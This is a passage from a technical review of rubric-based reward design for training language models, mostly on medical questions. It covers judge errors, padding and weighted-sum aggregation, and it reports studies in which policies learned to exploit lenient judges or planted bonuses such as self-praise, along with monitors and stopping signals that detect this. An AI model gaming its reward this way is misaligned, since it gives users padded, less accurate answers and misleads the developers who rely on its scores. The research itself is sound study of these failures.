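| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the parent to offer fluids and to seek help if the child stops passing urine | Tells the parent to offer fluids |
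| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Warns the patient not to stop steroid tablets suddenly | Says the tablets are important and a doctor will review the dose |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | States that a severe headache that peaks within a minute needs emergency care | Says that severe headaches can be serious |

The judge's most common mistake by far, at 32.9% of all cases, was to credit a criterion when the answer met only one of its two linked requirements. The second type includes answers that make the right recommendation but omit the reason or qualification the criterion demands. Most loose matches addressed the right topic without making the required claim.

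The judge already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part, except for lists of examples introduced by "such as", so stricter instructions alone may not help much. Splitting a compound criterion into two would keep the judge from crediting all of it when the answer meets only half, although the researchers did not test this.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion in each category was nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training or between fields. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. However, one language model described every case and another classified it, so some of the similarity could come from how those models use the categories.

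### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is based on the assumption that the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. To test this assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The table gives the models' macro F1 scores out of 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
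| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These results support the ranking of the two training judges, but the gap between them is smaller than their agreement with the panel suggests. In medicine, the panel rejects 15% to 21% of the criteria newly credited by gpt-oss-120b, but some of these rejections may be wrong, because the panel matches the experts no better than gpt-oss-120b does. The sharp rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain by panel error. However, the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not cover answers from a policy that has adapted to its judge.

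Agreement among three models is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence against paying for the most accurate judge. They trained Qwen3 policies with 12 different judges, then had three frontier models grade the results. The table shows some of the judges and the scores of two policies on 100 HealthBench Hard conversations. Agreement is the F1 score of the training judge's "met" verdicts against those of the same frontier models on 20 other conversations.

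| Training judge | Agreement | 8-billion-parameter policy | 1.7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 31 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 3 |
| None (untrained policy) | | 16 | 8 |

A judge's agreement score was a poor predictor of how well policies trained with it would perform, although LFM2 24B, which had the lowest score, was one of the two judges that gave the worst results. Training with it cut the small policy's answers from an average of 808 tokens to about one. But an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B was as good as one trained with the more accurate model from the same family, while Qwen3 8B, which had the same agreement score as Gemma 4 26B, left every policy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues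 could not identify the cause.

The ranking is poor partly because agreement counts every verdict equally, whereas GRPO depends on weighted differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that is equally lenient to all answers would score badly on agreement but do little harm in training. Twenty conversations are also a small sample for ranking judges.

Training length may explain much of the apparent conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues. The HealthBench runs by Plesner and colleagues lasted about 100 updates. After about as many updates, the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained under weak and strong judges were only 1.1 points apart, and the weak judge's policy had not yet begun to decline. The comparison is rough because update size differs between the studies, but a weak judge may be adequate for a short run and harmful in a long one.

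Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude graded one criterion at a time, while Gemma graded up to three. Plesner and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the frontier judges, so they cannot say how much better the resulting policy would be. They also did no controlled repeats, so gaps of a few points between judges may be due to chance.

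### Models that grade themselves

Using the policy itself as the judge takes the least compute, since it needs no second model. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset. At each update, the current version of the policy graded its own answers against the physicians' criteria. For comparison, they trained another copy with the original Qwen3-32B as a fixed judge.

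With GPT-4.1 as the final grader, the untrained model scored 14.7 on HealthBench Hard. Training with the fixed judge raised the score to 44.6, and training with self-grading raised it to 50.0. Self-grading also used half as many processors and made each update 25% to 35% shorter. A second self-graded run, with a different level of randomness in the judge's verdicts, scored 48.6, so the advantage over the fixed judge did not depend on one run.

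Qwen3-32B graded leniently, giving the untrained model's answers 28.8, almost twice the score from GPT-4.1. Training still succeeded, probably because much of this leniency applied equally to competing answers. The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not decline during training, so its reward remained usable. However, the answers became longer and less clear, and the scores are not adjusted for length.

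The decline in the Qwen3 8B result above was more likely caused by the judge or its set-up than by self-grading. The 8-billion-parameter policy fell from 16 to 8 when it judged itself, but the same judge also damaged the 4-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies, which were not grading themselves. Small models may still be less stable as judges. Ye and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B training broke down into repetitive text after about 600 updates, while Qwen3-32B remained stable.

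Self-grading is riskier when the model also decides what counts as correct. Some methods treat a model's most common answer as the correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of such a reward fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 updates, even as the reward kept rising. Ye and colleagues' policy could not drift in quite this way, because physicians had written its criteria.

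### Biases added on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weakness in the reward a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known weaknesses to see when the policy found them. They trained Qwen3-4B on the usual rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. They also tracked the rubric score without the bonus, which showed whether the answers were still improving.

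They tested four features on HealthBench and four on an instruction-following dataset, one per run. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between updates 68 and 478. The table gives results for the three features that the policy exploited on HealthBench.

| Rewarded feature | Exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | | 47.4 |
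| Polite or reassuring closing phrases | Update 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular closing words | Update 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Update 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse than no training at all. The policy was late to discover this bonus, though. In the first 60 updates, polite closings were about equally common in good and poor answers, but self-praise was more common in poor ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. On both datasets, the policy discovered features faster when they already tended to accompany good answers. This could make some judge errors hard to notice, because the behaviour they reward initially looks like part of the improvement.

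The experiment shows how exploitation can develop, but not how often it occurs with real judges. A bonus of 0.5 is much larger than the value of most criteria, and Wang and colleagues tested only one small policy.

### When to stop training

Stopping training at the right time would have avoided the declines in these experiments, but the declines do not show up in the training reward, and running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal computed from the policy alone.

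It relies on the fact that a model writes much better answers if it can read the rubric. The untrained medical model earned 75% of the panel's points with the criteria in its instructions, compared with 25% without them. Training should teach the policy to write that kind of answer unaided. To measure progress, the researchers have the current policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

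gap = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as probable on average. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. If the policy starts learning tricks that raise the judge's score without meeting the criteria, the gap should stop closing.

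In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the highest panel reward. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward peaked only near the end, after the panel reward had begun to fall. The correlation between the gap and the panel reward was at least 0.91 in each run, but two measures that both improve for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. Longer answers do not explain why the gap closed, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

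The practical benefit, measured in panel reward, was modest. For the three medical policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The method also assumes that the rubric describes a good answer, so it cannot detect a missing criterion.

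Another option is to look for suspicious patterns in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards from their six exploited runs, but not the separate rubric scores. The agent placed the start of exploitation within the reference range in four runs and missed by five or six updates in the other two. Simpler monitors that read samples from 16 checkpoints failed to raise an alarm in three of the six runs.

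A developer can also make the reward harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update, so no criterion counted toward the reward every time. They used the same selection for all answers to a prompt to keep their rewards comparable. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with half the criteria removed averaged 30.1 on HealthBench Hard, as graded by Claude, compared with 28.2 without removal. The best scores during training were almost identical, at 31.5 and 31.2, so the method mainly slowed the decline, and stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked about as well.

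## Why a higher rubric score can mean a worse answer

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse of two answers. To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two training judges. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Judging errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because gpt-oss-120b agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel did.

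When the panel worked without the rubric, it also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

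The trained model improved only on completeness, and its answers became nearly three times as long. The judges on the panel could not see the rubric for the prompt, but they had general instructions to penalise padding and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This partly explains the low marks for conciseness. No physician took part in the comparison, and clinicians in the MedArena votes tended to choose the longer answer. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a false medical claim is a fault in both short and long answers.

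### Criteria that reward adding something

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. As with the generated rubrics described earlier, listing what a good answer needs is easier than listing every way it might go wrong.

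A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence-based, absence-based or neither. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The table also gives the share of each kind that the policy met before and after training.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
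| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoids particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers. The policy met more than twice as many of these criteria after training, yet the panel rated its answers slightly less safe. Advice to consult a doctor is easy to add to any answer, but it does not correct mistakes elsewhere in the answer.

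Presence-based criteria can be substantive. About half of the total weight goes to criteria that require a specific statement, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. But the judge checks only whether the answer includes that statement, so other claims in the answer could be false without affecting the verdict.

Longer answers contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met a larger share of the presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the share of criteria met (−0.01), so the policy apparently made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. Absence-based criteria had no such link with length.

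This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with more prohibitions. They also tested the policy on HealthBench conversations, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, and the panel could not see them when rating the answers, so their balance cannot explain the smaller fall. A more likely reason is that the policy padded these answers less. They grew by about two-thirds, while its answers to the other prompts nearly tripled in length.

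### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, because points from easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, even when the rubric includes it. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. Any peculiarity of that collection could therefore affect both studies.

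The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria was used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both.

Training the smaller model with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one HealthBench conversation, the user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

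To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. One version shortened the answers by halving the length limit, and another tripled the weight of critical criteria. Two other versions kept the wording of every criterion but changed how the verdicts were combined. One grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group. The other used implicit aggregation, which gives each answer one overall score for the whole rubric. The table shows averages over three training runs, with length in characters.

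| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using the overall score recovered nearly two-fifths. Both had higher coverage than the weighted sum. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test does not rule out padding as a cause. However, the grouped criteria produced better answers that were 50% longer, so length alone cannot explain the loss.

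The score fell with all three graders, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the grader. It fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 points (from 78.0 to 69.8) with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, so it is a reasonable grader but not a precise one.

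In a repeat of the experiment, most of the decline in appropriateness came within the first 50 updates, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8. Early stopping limited the damage from a lenient judge, but it would help much less here because the decline came so early.

### How grouping changes the incentive

The method that the researchers propose, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups before training begins. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. Let q_i be 1 if an answer meets requirement i or avoids fault i, and 0 otherwise. A group's score s_k is the product of its q values, so a single failure makes it zero. Its weight W_k is the sum of the weights of its criteria. The reward is then

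r = Σ W_k s_k / Σ W_k

In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one verdict, but the formula shows what that verdict is meant to capture.

Now suppose that the policy satisfies criterion i with probability p_i, independently of the others. Under a plain weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ w_i p_i / W, where W is the total weight. A small rise in p_i then increases the expected reward at the rate

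w_i / W

This rate is the same however difficult the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets right. With groups, the chance of satisfying a whole group is the product of its probabilities, so the rate becomes

(W_k / W) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

A criterion is worth little if the rest of its group usually fails, and a great deal if it is the last one missing.

The bicarbonate rubric from earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose the correct dose, the case for partial correction and the warning about overcorrection form one group with a weight of 2.6, and the four criteria about the working form another with a weight of 2.7. The probabilities below are invented.

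| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Incentive, weighted sum | Incentive, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 20% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Case for partial correction | 50% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Warning about overcorrection | 90% | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Within a group, the incentive is largest for the criterion that the policy meets least often, regardless of that criterion's weight. But several difficult criteria in one group can remove the incentive altogether. If the policy argued for partial correction only 10% of the time, the incentive to get the dose right would drop from 0.22 to 0.04.

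### What grouping leaves unsolved

In the bicarbonate example, the weighted sum gave 0.68 to answer A, which had the wrong dose, and 0.49 to answer B, which had the right one. With the groups above, A fails the group that contains the dose but passes the group for the working, so it scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. B passes the dose group but fails the working group, so it scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Grouping reduces the gap from 0.19 to 0.02, but the answer with the wrong dose still scores higher.

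Narrowing the gap between A and B may not help. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each sample, so if half the answers are like A and half are like B, their advantages are +1 and −1 under either reward. A smaller gap matters only when the sample includes other answers whose scores differ by more.

The result also depends on a judgment about how to group the criteria. If the dose were grouped with the working, A would fail both groups and score zero, while B would earn 1.6/5.3, or 0.30, for its partial correction and warning. If all seven criteria formed one group, both answers would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from the comparison.

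Compensation remains because the reward still adds up the groups. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the expected tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer that failed to treat the accident as urgent could still score 0.75 (174 of 233 points) from the other three groups. The rubric gives twice as many points for explaining possible causes as for recognising the emergency.

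ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. For instance, the first group above fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. To see how each reward would change, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups only | ProRubric |
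|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, and the failure clauses heavily penalized a needless test. But deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under any of the rewards. The untrained model's answers probably failed many groups already, and a group that already scores zero can't lose more points.

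After training, ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Its appropriateness fell less than the weighted sum's but was still well below the untrained model's, and its answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Adding a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 48.0 but lowered its coverage to 30.5. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

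### The same reward in four fields

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria: whether an answer addressed the main request first, suited the person's situation, left out useless material and separated established claims from uncertain ones. They tested 200 prompts in each field. The last two columns show how much edits to the untrained model's answers raised the weighted sum.

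| Field | Change after training, weighted sum | Change after training, ProRubric | Payment for naming an item | Payment for adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine did worst, and it was also the field where mentioning an item without substance gained the most reward. The science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Science answers still became less focused, because adding relevant material raised the reward even when nobody had requested it.

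These incentives do not explain the results in writing, where answers improved even though adding substance was rewarded about as much as in dialogue. Stories and reports may benefit from more material, and the untrained model scored lowest in writing, at 38.9. The researchers leave the question open. They also cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of its rubrics' form, because the science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others averaged between 27 and 32.

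Training made answers worse overall in medicine but not in writing, according to two judges that compared whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner, while in writing they almost never preferred it. They disagreed in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness of the trained model's science answers than to their length, even though it nearly always failed them on the separate criterion about useless material.

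The effect of grouping the original criteria also varied by field. In dialogue, it restored appropriateness to its level before training in the one run tested. In science, it recovered only 2.6 points, and using a single overall score recovered between 0.5 and 3.2. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. The claim that aggregation alone causes the loss is therefore weaker in science than in medicine or dialogue.

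### Other ways to combine verdicts

A developer can avoid adding up scores for different qualities by training on one quality at a time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction-following, context awareness and communication, and switches the reward from one class to the next between training stages. This raised HealthBench scores by 1 to 3 points for models of four sizes.

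Lan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that averaging blurs the differences between answers. If five equally weighted classes have the same variance and pairwise correlations of 0.3, their average has only 44% of the variance of a single class. But Lan and colleagues use the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Lower variance therefore matters only if it creates more ties or lets random judging errors hide real differences. Each class is also still a weighted sum, and the completeness stage does not penalise inaccurate answers.

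Examination theory offers another approach. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The chance that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

P = Φ(a_j (z − b_j))

Here b_j is the criterion's difficulty, a_j is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. If a_j is 1, an answer one unit better has an 84% chance. The reward is the quality z that best fits all the verdicts, given a prior that most answers are near average. Two answers with equal points can therefore receive different rewards.

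One 4-billion-parameter policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with this method than with a weighted sum. Two other policies did about equally well with either, but all three gave shorter answers with this method. With this method, judging only the most informative half of the criteria also worked almost as well as a weighted sum of all of them. However, the method treats all criteria as measures of one shared quality, which is doubtful if more complete answers are less accurate. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the reward, so meeting easy criteria can still make up for missing a critical one.

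A different problem arises when judges report a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. If a judge's scores for met and unmet cases differ by 20 points on one criterion and by 5 on another, the first counts four times as much. Rescaling the gaps to be equal reduced the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps.

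Fan and colleagues instead cap extreme scores at limits calculated from each group of answers. Training on writing tasks with capped scores raised the WritingBench result from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with uncapped scores raised it to 45.8. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria an answer meets, so by design an answer can make up for failing some criteria by meeting others.

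*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous reward for questions about the heart. The reward function takes the share of positive points earned, subtracts a penalty for faults and raises the result to a power. One version also multiplies this by a bonus for rubrics with more criteria. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, accuracy was 36.2% for the base model, 39.6% with explicit aggregation, 41.2% with implicit aggregation and 50.2% with the continuous reward.

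The bonus probably doesn't explain the gain, because all answers to a prompt share the same bonus and it cancels out in GRPO, just as a rubric's total weight does. A second continuous reward scored almost the same, at 49.8%. The gain may come from the separate penalty for faults or from the shape of the reward curve, but Ahmadi and colleagues did not isolate either in these comparisons.

### How far the two explanations conflict

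*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the weighted sum as an alternative explanation to missing criteria, but its own experiments support both. In one experiment, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added to every rubric a single criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it had with grouping and no new criterion.

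The two remedies also work together. Adding the criterion raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with implicit aggregation. If both remedies corrected the same weakness, combining them should have helped much less. The new criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria measure, so the experiment may overstate its benefit. Still, the improvement is direct evidence that the original rubrics left out something important.

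ProRubric combines the two remedies, because a failure clause is in effect a new prohibition. Implicit aggregation, in which a judge gives one overall score, doesn't isolate the effect of the weighted sum either, because the judge can mark down irrelevant material that no criterion mentions. The best evidence against the weighted sum comes from three runs that grouped the original criteria without rewriting them. They scored 38.8, 31.9 and 33.9 on appropriateness, while the best of the three weighted-sum runs scored 28.4.

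However, compensation between criteria cannot account for the whole loss. In one version of ProRubric, all the criteria were in a single group, so answers could not recover points from another group. The model trained with it scored 36.9, still 17 points below the untrained model. About two-thirds of its sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, which weakened the training signal but does not explain why the answers got worse.

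The explanations are therefore mostly complementary. A weighted sum adds points for each extra item, and a rubric with few prohibitions deducts nothing if the item is irrelevant or the text around it is wrong, so a padded answer benefits from both.

Judging errors may also have contributed. None of the experiments replaced the training judge, Doubao-mini. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected a positive consensus criterion, the related model Doubao-lite still credited it 44% to 46% of the time for the trained policy, up from 27.5% for the untrained model. The policy may have lost some appropriateness by learning what this family of judges accepts.

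The rubrics were still useful for choosing between ordinary answers. RubricHub includes a set of example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. A model trained to imitate them scored 66.3 on appropriateness, 12 points above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. The quality of the example answers may explain part of that gain, but selecting them by rubric score did not cause the collapse seen when a policy wrote its own answers to maximise the score.

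## Moving a reward function into a new domain

The weighted sum improved writing but made medical answers worse, so a reward that suits one field can fail in another. Developers still want to reuse rewards because expert labels and criteria are expensive. Domain adaptation means taking a reward function developed in one field, the source domain, and making it score answers reliably in another, the target domain. For example, a developer might have millions of votes on everyday chat answers but none from cardiologists.

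### What can change between domains

A reward function scores an answer y to a prompt x. A new domain can bring any of three changes, alone or together.

| Change | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | p(x) | A reward developed on examination questions has to score replies to worried parents |
| Different answers | p(y given x) | The policy begins to write longer answers, with mistakes that the reward's training data did not contain |
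| Different standard | f(x, y), the score an answer deserves | Advice to call 911 about chest pain is right in the United States but not in Britain, where the number is 999 |

Unlabelled prompts and answers from the target domain can show what its texts look like, but not which answers its experts prefer. If those experts judge answers by a new standard, the reward function must be adapted using labels, criteria or reference answers that reflect it.

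### Aligning two domains without new labels

DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses preference labels from the source domain and unlabeled prompts and answers from the target domain. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Two small components take the embedding as input. The reward head outputs a score, and the critic head outputs a number that helps to tell the two domains apart.

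1. The critic learns to give high numbers to source texts and low numbers to target texts. A penalty limits how steeply its output can change, since it could otherwise widen the gap just by multiplying its outputs. The largest gap possible under such a limit is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.
2. The language model adjusts its embeddings to shrink that gap while the critic stays fixed.
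3. The language model and the reward head learn from the labelled source pairs, using the same Bradley-Terry objective as an ordinary reward model.

Suppose the source is English and the target is Korean. The preference loss separates good English answers from bad ones, and the alignment moves Korean answers among the English ones. If good Korean answers end up near good English answers, the reward head can score them correctly without Korean labels.

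Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the reward model's error, defined as the average probability it gives to the wrong choice in a pair:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K is the maximum rate at which the reward can change. If the source error is 0.25, K is 1 and W is 0.2, the target error is at most 0.35.

In the theorem, W is the distance between the texts themselves, which training cannot change. DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings, so the guarantee carries over only if the embeddings keep whatever separates good answers from bad ones in both domains, which they may not do. Suppose 80% of the source answers are good but only 40% of the target answers are. If the two sets of embeddings match perfectly, 80% of the target answers will get the high scores of good source answers, but at least half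 of those will be bad.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages for accuracy on preference pairs and, in the last row, the correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to informal Reddit posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
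| Parts of student essays to whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on target labels in the language test. But the researchers made the Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs by translating English ones and keeping the labels, so the standard for judging responses could not change. The same is true of the Reddit test, where a model rewrote informal posts in formal language. The safety examples all came from one dataset. Only the essay test used separately collected scores for a different task, and there DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap. The whole essays were also much longer, so a different standard may not be the only reason DIAL did worse on that test.

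DIAL can also adapt the reward model as a policy's answers change. After each round of policy training, Wu and Choudhury realigned the reward model, using the policy's latest answers as unlabelled target data. On questions that a model should sometimes answer and sometimes refuse, this policy improved faster and did better on a held-out test than one trained with a fixed reward model. The method would be riskier if the policy had learned to exploit the reward, because the alignment step makes new answers resemble the old ones whether or not they are as good.

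### Whether medicine shares a standard with other fields

The bound assumes that one true reward function applies to both domains. If the standards differ, it needs another term:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W + D

D is the share of target pairs on which the two standards favour different answers. Reversing the correct choice in a pair changes the error on that pair by at most 1, so the average error changes by at most D. Alignment can reduce the distance between embeddings but not D. If general users and clinicians disagree on 15% of medical pairs, even perfect alignment could leave an extra error of up to 0.15.

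Wu and Choudhury describe a simple case in which aligning the source and target domains fails. The task is to pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruit in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target domain. A model can align the two domains and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is always right in the source domain and always wrong in the target domain.

Measuring D in medicine would require lay people and clinicians to label the same pairs. The available evidence suggests D is not zero. In the study described earlier, lay participants rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Lay people presumably want accurate advice as much as clinicians do, but a reward model learns from the choices they make, including those they make because they can't spot errors. Medicine also lacks a single standard, since physicians sometimes disagree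 even about HealthBench's consensus criteria. The assumption is more reasonable when a developer translates clinicians' labels into another language, if both countries follow similar guidelines.

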